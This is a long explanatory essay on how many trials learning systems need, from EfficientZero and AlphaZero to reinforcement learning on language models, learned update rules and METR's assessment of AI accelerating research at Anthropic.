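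A small population can train a network from scratch when the task is easy. Dailey and colleagues used only 16 copies to train a randomly initialised network with 60,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. With only ten digits to choose from, an untrained network gets some answers right by luck, which it would not on a Countdown puzzle. The starting point and the reward therefore matter as much as the number of parameters.

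### Practising in a learned model

An RL system can also reduce the number of trials it needs by training in a simulator that it has learned from experience, as EfficientZero does. Atari games have long been the standard test, because there are dozens of them and every system gets the same screens and scoring.

DeepMind's DQN, published in full in 2015, learned to estimate the future score each action would lead to. It stored past play and learned from each moment several times. Researchers typically trained it on 200 million frames of each game, about 39 days of continuous play, while the human testers it competed with had practised each game for about two hours.

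The Atari 100k benchmark, introduced in 2019, gives a system a similar amount of practice. It allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the system gets 400,000 frames per game, or just under two hours of play. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and the human tester gets 1. SimPLe, the first system built for the benchmark, learned to predict the next frames of video and practised in its predictions, but its median score was only 0.14.

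EfficientZero passed the human testers two years later, with a median of 1.09 and a mean of 1.94. It came close to DQN's results with a 500th of the play. It doesn't predict the whole screen. Instead, it learns three things:

- how to turn the screen into a compact internal description;
- how an action changes that description and what reward follows;
- which actions look promising and how much reward to expect from there.

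Before each real action, the system uses these predictions to search ahead along 50 simulated paths. It then trains its policy to choose the actions the search selected. It also goes back over old games with its latest network, so the same recorded moment can provide better training each time. To keep its predictions accurate, it is trained to match its predicted internal description of the next screen to the one it computes from the real screen.

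Its successor, EfficientZero V2, raised the median to 1.29 and the mean to 2.43 in 2024. The mean is much higher because a few games allow scores many times higher than a human's. The system still does badly in some games that need long exploration before any reward. People have an advantage in those games because they can guess from the pictures what to do, as Dubey and colleagues showed with a platform game.

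The two-hour results therefore don't apply to every Atari game. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57, which gives itself extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, became the first system to beat the human testers at all 57 games in the usual set. It needed nearly 80 billion frames, or more than 40 years of play. Two years later, another DeepMind system did the same with 390 million frames, about 200 times fewer but still about 75 days of play.

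Systems can also learn from less play without planning. In 2023, BBF achieved roughly human-level results on Atari 100k without searching ahead in a learned model. It used a larger network than earlier systems of its kind and updated it many times for each real action. Some of EfficientZero's advantage over DQN probably also comes from better networks and heavier reuse of data, so the factor of 500 doesn't measure the benefit of planning alone.

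By 2025, learned models could handle much richer games. Dreamer 4 learned to simulate Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised entirely inside its simulation. In tests in the real game, it collected diamonds, a task that takes thousands of actions, though in fewer than 1% of attempts. Most of the recordings did not need to show which keys the players had pressed. The system needed no trials of its own in the real game, but it relied on recordings of people who had already explored the game and found diamonds.

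#### The cost of imagined experience

Simulated trials still take computation. EfficientZero simulates 50 paths per action, or five million over 100,000 actions, and many more when it goes back over old games. The factor of 500 applies only to real play, and the saving in computation is much smaller, if there is one at all.

Byrnes would count AlphaZero's games even if they were imagined, and adds that people who play chess in their heads mostly stop paying attention to their surroundings, so mental practice takes time they could have spent on real experience. A benchmark that counts only real frames leaves out the time machines spend on imagined practice.

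### Opponents of equal strength

In a competitive game, a system can practise against itself. In 2017, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training, or nearly 1,400 games a second. Someone who played ten games a day for 40 years would play 146,000, about one three-hundredth as many. AlphaZero knew the rules but started with random parameters and saw no human games.

Its network takes a position and produces a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of the final result. During training, AlphaZero explored about 800 continuations before each move, guided by the network, and usually found a better choice than the network's first guess. After the game, training reduced

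(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where *z* is the actual result and π(a) is the share of the search that went to move *a*. The first part teaches the network to predict who will win. The second teaches it to choose at once the moves that it previously found only by searching, which makes the next search better still. The network therefore gets a lesson from every move as well as from the result. Most of that extra information comes from computation. If a game lasts about 100 moves, counting both sides, 44 million games involved roughly 3.5 trillion explored continuations.

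The result itself is most informative when the players are evenly matched. If a player wins with probability *p* and there are no draws, the average information in the result is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The result of a game provides one bit of information on average when each side wins half the time, 0.47 bits when one side wins 90% of games, and 0.08 bits when it wins 99%. A beginner who loses 999 games out of 1,000 to a grandmaster gets about 0.01 bits per game. Because the losses all look the same, the beginner can't tell whether today's opening was better than yesterday's. A system that plays against a copy of itself always has an opponent of about the right strength. The opponent improves as the system does, so nobody has to design a series of harder tests.

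Training against an evenly matched opponent can leave a player with weaknesses. Two players can cycle through strategies, each learning to beat the other's latest one while forgetting how to beat an older one, which is partly why AlphaStar's agents trained in a league. A player also learns little about positions that neither side reaches. KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned by self-play, lost more than 97% of its games to an opponent that other researchers had trained specifically to find its weaknesses. That opponent was poor enough in general for amateurs to beat, but it exploited a gap that tens of millions of games of ordinary self-play had not exposed.

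Better design has also made self-play more efficient. KataGo's developer, David Wu, reported in 2019 that his improvements to AlphaZero's method cut the computation needed to learn Go about 50-fold compared with similar programs.

### Savings on narrow tasks

The table compares each method with a particular alternative, so the rows don't form a ranking.

| Method | Alternative | Trials or experience | Computation |
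|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Testing 7 billion parameters one at a time | One pass forward and back instead of 7 billion tests | Over 2 billion times less |
| ES with 30 copies, after pretraining | PPO and GRPO on Countdown | Usually over 5 times fewer answers | No direct measurement, but no backward pass |
| ES with a million copies, from scratch | Backpropagation on a small language model | Same data per step | About 180 times more |
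| EfficientZero | DQN, at similar Atari scores | 500 times less real play | Unknown, because imagined play adds to it |
| An equal opponent | One who wins 99% of games | Up to 12 times more information per result | Same per game |
| KataGo | Similar Go programs | No single figure | About 50 times less |

Multiplying these savings together would be a mistake because some of them overlap. DQN, AlphaZero and EfficientZero all use backpropagation, so the factor of 500 comes on top of the gain from gradients, but it overlaps with the gains from larger networks and reused data. Savings on one task also don't necessarily carry over to the next. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go in three separate runs, each starting from random parameters, so the 44 million games of chess it played did not help it learn Go.

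## How much language models learn per trial from reinforcement learning

AlphaZero could learn something from every move because it searched ahead from each position. During RL, a language model typically writes thousands of tokens and then gets a single score. Its one big advantage over AlphaZero is that pretraining has already taught it enough to succeed occasionally. Researchers disagree about how much this head start makes up for the sparse feedback.

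### One step of training

The method works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and coding exercises. In a typical set-up, described in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the model receives 48 mathematics problems at each step and writes 16 solutions to each, or 768 rollouts in total. A solution can include up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning before the final write-up. A program called a verifier then compares each final answer with the correct one. For coding exercises, it would run tests instead. In the simplest scheme, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

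The training program compares rollouts on the same problem. If rollout *i* earned the reward rᵢ, its "advantage" is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose four of the 16 solutions are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The policy gradient update applies a solution's advantage to every token in it. If a wrong solution contains 50 good steps and one mistake, the update pushes down the probability of all 51. The good steps regain probability only because they also appear in correct solutions.

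If all 16 solutions are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Khatri and colleagues got better final results when they left such problems out of the update. Permanently dropping a problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time also helped.

### Bits per rollout

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared this feedback with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). GPT-3's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4's about 100,000, so specifying one token takes roughly 16 bits, and a model can learn at most about that much from each token of training text. Much of the text becomes predictable once the model has learned some language, and Ord estimates that the model learns about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

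In RL, a reward that can only be 0 or 1 carries at most one bit per rollout. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a school mathematics competition, and a later version used about 23,000, so each received less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. An agent that writes a million tokens on a software task gets at most one bit for all of them. If a pretraining token supplies about three bits, it supplies about 30,000 times as much information as a token in a 10,000-token rollout, and three million times as much as one in a million-token rollout.

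Ord points out that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less. The limit for pretraining seems especially far above what models learn. As a check, he divides GPT-4's estimated storage by the number of tokens in its training data and gets about 3 bits per token. But the Llama 3 model in Patel's comparison can store only about 0.07 bits per token of training text. If a model retains only that much from pretraining, but retains all the information available from RL, the ratio for 10,000-token rollouts falls from 30,000 to about 700.

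Patel made a further point, which is that most rollouts carry much less than one bit. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability *p*, its pass rate. A supervised example, which shows the model the right answer, provides

−log₂ p bits

A verdict of pass or fail provides the same average information as the result of a game won with probability *p*, which is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

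At a pass rate of one in 1,000, the right answer provides about 10 bits. The verdict provides only about 0.011 bits, as little as the beginner got from each game against a grandmaster. At a pass rate of one half, each provides exactly one bit.

| Pass rate | Bits from the right answer | Bits from pass or fail | Chance that 16 rollouts include both a pass and a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 | 0.016% |
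| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 | 81% |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | Over 99.9% |
| 99 in 100 | 0.014 | 0.081 | 15% |

RL appears to come out ahead in the bottom row only because the two formulas measure slightly different things. One measures how surprising a particular answer is, and the model already expected this one. The other averages the surprise over passing and failing. When a question has one right answer, learning that answer is always at least as informative as learning whether a guess was correct, since anyone who knows the answer can check the guess.

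As the last column shows, at a pass rate of one in 1,000, more than 98% of groups of 16 produce no update. A rare success then causes one large update, so training is also erratic. Patel expects a model that starts from nothing to spend most of its training in this range, because each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes roughly the same computation. Self-play keeps a player's pass rate near one half, but the difficulty of a mathematics problem doesn't adjust to the model's ability.

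### Why a few bits can be enough

In July 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge pointed out that RL on language models works far better than these calculations suggest. Large gains can appear within ten steps of RL, while ten steps of pretraining achieve almost nothing. A few hundred to a few thousand RL steps can take a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly.

Millidge's explanation is that text prediction and RL supply information about different things. Most of what a model learns by predicting text has little to do with any particular task, and the exact wording of a step in a solution rarely affects the answer. A reward depends only on whether the model succeeded, so the few bits RL provides are all relevant to the task. He adds that training a model to imitate its own successful solutions works less well than RL, even though imitation provides feedback on every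 token. That fits his explanation, but it isn't a clean test, because a model that imitates only its successes learns nothing from its failures.

The model that learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to only 13 parameters also supports his view. At 16 bits per parameter, those changes amount to 208 bits, and a single training step with 768 rollouts could in principle supply more.

A small number of training steps can include a very large number of trials. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. In each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, for a total of more than 1.6 million attempts, or about 34 per problem. A student who tried ten problems a day would need about 450 years to make as many attempts. RL on language models therefore takes little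 calendar time and few updates, but it still needs many trials.

Millidge also accepts that RL works only when pretraining has brought the model close to the desired behaviour. RL could not teach a network a language from scratch, because that takes far too many bits. For hard tasks, developers now often add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict examples resembling the task, so that some rollouts succeed when RL begins. Ord similarly suspects that RL greatly deepens the skills developers choose to train but improves little else, whereas pretraining improved thousands of skills that nobody had in mind.

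One reader of Ord's work raised a more basic objection, that the number of bits entering a model's parameters does not measure how capable it becomes. RL may have supplied about a millionth of the information in OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but o3 was clearly more than a millionth better than its predecessor, GPT-4o. The objection seems right, so readers can infer little about the ratio between two gains in ability from a ratio of 30,000 between two bit counts. Bit counts are more useful for predicting that RL will fail when the pass rate is close to zero. Researchers have to measure performance to find out how fast RL works when it succeeds.

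### What more computation buys

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* uses graphs that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models. Giving o1 100 times as much computation for thinking raised its score on the AIME mathematics exam from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord estimates that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL. The slope of the RL graph implies about 4,300 times. A later graph that includes o3, where the score rose from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude, implies about 7,400. On any of these figures, RL computation has to grow by about twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking computation to produce the same gain.

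Companies could afford huge increases in RL at first because they had started with so little. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL used only 3.75% as much computation as its pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once RL uses as much computation as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI indicated that its Grok 4 had reached this level by July 2025. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* forecasts that growth in RL computation will slow at this level from tenfold every few months to about fourfold a year. A 10,000-fold increase would then take almost seven years.

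At his most pessimistic, Ord estimates that RL would need a million times more computation to match the improvement from one numbered GPT model to the next. This is also his least reliable estimate, because it combines his reading of the graphs with other people's estimates of how thinking time trades off against pretraining.

#### Two replies to Ord

Ord had linked the slow gains to RL's lack of information per token. When he posted the essay on a forum, as *How well does RL scale?*, one commenter replied that this can't be the whole explanation. If RL needed 10,000 times as much computation at every stage, the curve on a logarithmic graph would move sideways but would be just as steep. Ord agreed, and the two of them worked out a partial explanation from the length of rollouts. During DeepSeek-R1's training, the average length rose roughly in line with the number of steps, from 500 to about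 9,000 tokens. If the length grows in proportion to the number of steps *s*, the total computation C grows as s², so

log s = ½ log C + constant

A score that rises steadily with log *s* therefore rises only half as fast with log C. The commenter guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pretraining, whereas Ord's figures imply three times as many. Developers could also reduce the problem by limiting the length of rollouts.

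Another commenter argued that RL's main benefit is to raise the level of performance at which more thinking stops helping, and that the comparison with thinking time misses this. On this view, GPT-4 would not match GPT-5 however long it thought. Ord answered that RL does make longer reasoning useful, and that most of its benefit comes from this, but that users then pay for the extra reasoning every time. His answer matters a great deal for the cost of running AI systems but less for how fast they learn, since a model that can use a long chain of reasoning has learned a skill the earlier model lacked.

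AI systems have improved a great deal since Ord wrote in October 2025, but companies rarely publish how much RL they used, so the overall pace of progress cannot settle the dispute.

#### Controlled experiments

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how performance depends on RL computation. They fitted the pass rate on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

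R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model makes 50% of its total gain by C_mid, 91% by ten times C_mid and 99% by a hundred times. The second tenfold increase in computation adds only a fifth as much as the first.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run correctly predicted performance over the next 50,000. The performance ceiling depended on the method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. With one-sixth as much RL computation, a larger model overtook the final performance of an eight-billion-parameter model.

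To study what pretraining contributes, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on records of human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used RL on chess puzzles. Models that had become better at predicting human moves did better after RL, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models trained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of computation to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total grew. A one-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same general pattern.

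This is good evidence for Millidge's claim that RL depends on a strong starting point, and it suggests that improving the model before RL begins could speed RL up. But within any one run, Shen and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in RL computation added about the same number of percentage points. If each rollout uses a similar amount of computation, the tenth million rollouts add far less than the first million.

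Even that steady gain doesn't always last. Cheng and colleagues extended two of their runs from 200 to 350 steps, nearly doubling the computation. The model trained on mathematics alone kept improving at about the predicted rate, but the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Performance was also harder to predict on coding and planning tests than on mathematics tests.

RL on games shows a similar pattern without any language model. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents from scratch on two video games and rated them with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. Each tenfold increase in computation added about 220 to 240 points, so the new agent would outscore the old one about four times in five. Their predictions held for training runs up to a hundred times larger. But they doubt that every environment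 has such a law, because in one game the best network size sometimes fell as computation increased.

Developers can also use computation to make more attempts, or rollouts, at each problem. At a pass rate of one in 1,000, a group of 16 rollouts has a 1.6% chance of including a success, and a group of 512 has a 40% chance. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of up to 2,048 rollouts, using about 120,000 GPU-hours. The best group size rose with the compute budget, but groups larger than about 512 brought no further gain, and on hard problems the gains stopped at smaller sizes. Larger groups also left less computation for the successive updates the model needed.

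### New abilities or existing ones

RL might teach a model to solve problems it could never have solved before, or it might only make the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For a problem with pass rate *p*, it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems, and the original model solves each of them 1% of the time. After RL, the model solves one of them 60% of the time and never solves the other. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 1% to 30%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only one.

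In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that the original models caught up with their RL-trained versions when both had enough attempts. Cheng and colleagues found that, on most of their mathematics tests, RL raised the score with one attempt but lowered it with 1,024 attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites other research that found that habits such as checking an answer and backtracking from a mistake already exist before RL.

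They also found the opposite on BoxNet, a puzzle that the original model rarely solved. RL raised its success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt per problem and from 34% to 51% with 1,024, even though the training problems were all mathematical. This still doesn't prove that the model learned anything entirely new. A problem with a pass rate of one in 10,000 has only a 10% chance of being solved in 1,024 attempts, so it usually looks unsolvable. If RL raises the rate to one in 100, the problem looks newly solvable, even though the original model could already solve it occasionally.

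Cheng and colleagues then compared the approaches the models used on 240 questions, sampling 16 solutions per question from each model. RL reduced the average number of different approaches per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used an approach that did not appear among the original model's 16. On one coding question, for example, the original model compared every pair of positions in all 16 solutions, but the trained model used a faster search in 11 of its 16. Sixteen samples are too few to show that an approach is new, because an approach the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 about 44% of the time. The original model probably already used the faster search on rare occasions, and RL made it common.

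In chess, Shen and colleagues could measure the probability of every legal move instead of relying on a few samples. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. These mixed effects help explain why the larger models improved on single attempts while their pass@16 hardly changed.

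The clearest evidence for new abilities comes from tasks on which the original model never succeeds. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of programming problems on which ordinary RL failed because no rollout passed all the tests. The researchers first trained the model with partial credit for each test passed. It still solved fewer than 1% of the problems outright, but those few successes were enough for it to begin learning from a pass-or-fail reward. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, and then it suddenly found the key strategy for the whole family.

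Even if RL only makes rare successes common, it can greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts needs 1,000 attempts on average, plus some way to recognise the correct one. After RL has raised the pass rate to one half, it needs two on average. Natural selection also works largely by making rare variants common, and it has produced new abilities by repeating the process many times. It is harder to judge whether repeated rounds of RL on language models can do the same, because RL often eliminates rare approaches that might have been needed in a later round.

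### Getting more from each rollout

Partial credit, as in the programming experiment, is the simplest way to get more than one bit from a rollout, but it can mislead. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes a small test in which a network had to memorise a number.

| Possible numbers | Shown the answer | Told only right or wrong | Told how close it was |
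|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 trials | 19 trials | 7,004 trials |
| 100 | 2 trials | 129 trials | Not learned in 10,000 |
| 500 | 2 trials | 599 trials | Not learned in 10,000 |

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* explains the last column by saying that the network stopped improving once it got partial credit for near misses. When the same idea was tried with a language model, only 3 of 120 runs succeeded with any method, too few to give useful results. The experiment is therefore better as an illustration of the arithmetic of sparse rewards than as a prediction of what happens in large models.

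Another option is to train a second model to score each step of the reasoning. This could penalise only the mistake in a failed solution, not the 50 good steps. But running the second model also takes computation, as *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out, and the model may score steps incorrectly.

On-policy distillation has produced the largest measured savings. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a student model writes its own solutions, as in RL, and a stronger teacher model scores every token. The score for token *x* is

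log π_teacher(x) − log π_student(x)

where each π is the probability that the model gave to the token, based on everything before it. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 1%, the score is about −3.9. If they agree, it is zero. In one example, the question involved ice cubes in a hot frying pan, and the student treated it as pure arithmetic and forgot that they would melt. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began this line of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong answer at the end, which followed naturally from what the student had already written.

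The developers of the Qwen3 models compared this method with RL on an eight-billion-parameter model that scored 55% on AIME.

| Further training | AIME score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines Lab got a similar result with its own version, which raised a model's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. The lab estimates that imitating more of a teacher's written solutions would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether the total includes the computation used to produce those solutions.

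A tenfold saving with a better score is a large speed-up, but it is far smaller than the increase in feedback. If a rollout has 10,000 tokens, the student receives 10,000 scores instead of one. Many of those scores are close to zero or redundant, so most of the extra feedback apparently adds little. This is further evidence that counting bits greatly overstates how much RL loses by having only one reward per rollout.

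The method also needs a teacher that can already do the task. Thinking Machines Lab used Qwen3-8B, which its developers had trained to reason with RL, and the comparison doesn't count that earlier training. Distillation can pass on a skill quickly once some model has it, but developers still need rewards, human examples or some other source of feedback to teach a skill that no model has yet.

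## Whether AI is speeding up the search for better learning methods

People invented the learning methods described so far, from backpropagation to on-policy distillation. Their research plays the role of evolution's outer loop, and each round is much faster than in natural selection. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). AI could speed up the outer loop further by searching for learning methods itself or by taking over some of the researchers' work.

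### Learning rules that no person wrote

In most RL methods, people write the rule that turns an agent's experience into changes to its network. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* a system called DiscoRL that finds this rule automatically. In place of a handwritten rule, a second network, the teacher, takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input. It then outputs targets for how likely each action should be and what the agent should predict. The agent adjusts its parameters to bring its outputs closer to these targets. Some of the predictions have no preset meaning, so the teacher can use them to represent whatever quantities help agents learn.

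A population of agents learns from the same teacher in many games. The training program backpropagates through the agents' updates to calculate how a slightly different teacher would have changed their later rewards, then adjusts the teacher to increase those rewards. DiscoRL avoids the delay that Byrnes expected from an automated outer loop, because it improves the teacher many times during each agent's training. Natural selection can't do this, because it gets no feedback until an organism has reproduced or failed to.

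The first version, Disco57, found its best rule after about 600 million steps in each of 57 Atari games, equivalent to only three full-length training runs per game. A later version, Disco103, learned from 103 games and used 2,048 cores of Google's AI chips for 60 hours. If the chips ran at top speed, they performed just under 3 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than it took to train GPT-3 and less than a billion-billionth of the evolution anchor.

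Disco57 averaged 13.86 across the middle half of its Atari results, on a scale where a human tester scores 1. This was higher than any earlier rule. Luo and Li (2026) report in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* that DiscoRL could also match or beat human-designed rules on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and on the survival game Crafter. DiscoRL is a partial exception to Byrnes's observation that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm. People chose the agents' networks, the games and backpropagation, so the search designed one component of a learner whose other parts already worked. The search used little computation, but that is weak evidence of how much it would take to find the other parts.

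#### Random games as a training ground

Rule discovery needs varied tasks, and people designed all 103 of DiscoRL's games. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) instead builds games from random neural networks. One network determines how each action changes the state of the game. Another assigns a preferred action to every state, and the agent loses half a point whenever it does something else. A third adds or subtracts up to half a point depending on the state the agent reaches.

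Gaspard kept 16 such games in which a standard learner could beat simple fixed strategies, and used them to train a teacher for 224.8 million steps, about 1/150 of Disco57's total. New agents then learned from the trained teacher on 26 games, six of them designed by people. These agents did better than agents with an untrained teacher on all 26, but DQN, whose learning rule people wrote more than a decade ago, scored higher than they did on 25. The table gives average final scores on the six human-designed games after four million steps.

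| Game | Untrained teacher | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 also lost to DQN on four of the six games. The conditions were unlike those it was discovered under. The agents were small, read the Atari games' memory instead of the screen, and had four million steps, compared with 200 million in the published Atari tests. The table is therefore a poor guide to how good Disco103 can be, but it shows that a discovered rule can lose its advantage when conditions change.

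GREMLIN may have had too little training. Its games may also have been too easy in one respect, since they give a reward at every step and end after 128 steps. In Acrobot, by contrast, an agent has to swing back and forth to build momentum long before it reaches the goal. The results were also erratic. On Space Invaders, three of the five agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's average, while the other two scored 19 and 34.

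Disco103, a learning rule discovered in single-player games, can evidently be useful well outside them. Luo and Li tested it on cooperative tasks, where each agent's partner is learning too. In a navigation task, MAPPO, a widely used human-designed method, was ahead after 131,000 steps, but Disco103 overtook it when training lasted eight times as long. In Overcooked, a game about cooking in a cramped kitchen, agents trained with MAPPO worked well with their usual partners but scored an average of 2.99 with unfamiliar ones, compared with 9.96 for Disco103.

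### Language models that propose algorithms

Another way to run the outer loop is to have a language model write new algorithms as code. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this with evolving a rule inside a neural network and with condensing such a network into a short formula. Language models found good RL algorithms in few trials, provided they started from a good one. Formulas worked poorly for rules that take many inputs or keep a memory of earlier steps.

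Guiding the search with a language model can greatly reduce the number of trials. Goldie and colleagues note that the random search behind Lion, an earlier automatically discovered training algorithm, evaluated 30,000 programs in a single run, even though it started from algorithms people had designed. A search guided by a language model typically evaluates tens. The model's training data includes a great deal about such algorithms, so its proposals are much better than random mutations. This is another case of a fast learner relying on what it inherited, here decades of published research.

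In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which combines a language model with evolutionary search. The model generates changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system stores the results. It then adds the best programs to the model's prompt as examples to improve on.

AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the Gemini models that powered it. It made one important calculation 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. ShinkaEvolve, a similar system that Sakana AI released later that year, found a better way to spread work evenly across the parts of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token.

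A 1% saving is worth a lot of money on a large training run, but it is a small part of overall progress. If the computation needed for a given result falls threefold a year, methods improve by 1% about every three days. AlphaEvolve would have needed over a hundred such gains in a year to match that pace by itself. It also works only on problems with a fast automatic test, which rules out most new pretraining methods for large models.

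### How fast training methods improve

To judge whether AI is speeding up research as a whole, it helps to know how fast methods were improving before. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues compared language models published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain in efficiency a year. Their 95% confidence interval is wide, running from five to 14 months, or from 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold a year.

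Patel and Han (2026) found a gain of only 1.57-fold a year in a small-scale test, and better training data contributed more to it than better model recipes did. Over five years, a threefold annual gain compounds to 243-fold, while a 1.57-fold annual gain compounds to less than tenfold.

Scale may explain part of the difference. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) started from an estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding others from the literature brought the total to under 100-fold. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over the previous design grows with the amount of computation, so small tests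 miss most of it.

If this is right, some of the gains that researchers credit to better software occurred only because budgets grew, so a company with a fixed number of chips could not expect the full threefold gain to continue. The supply of data could also limit progress. AI systems can select and write training text, but if the best data still come from paid experts, faster AI research would not automatically produce those data faster.

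One good idea can also accelerate progress, without AI doing the research. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of capability, and finds that the best score began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on RL. AI tools were still of doubtful help then. Even in early 2025, a METR trial found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI.

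### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI now speeds up AI research comes from METR's study of Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined the company's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Progress was already fast in that earlier period, which falls almost entirely after the acceleration that Epoch AI found.

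The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval assumes that METR analysed the scores correctly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

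Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also mentions that the index covers mostly tasks with checkable answers, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes grown less than the models' real-world effects.

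Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the acceleration of 1.7 previously reported in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer internal models. Outsiders cannot test those unreleased models.

#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, an 80% share means that AI alone would have raised it about 1.8-fold. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant and that it makes few fully autonomous contributions.

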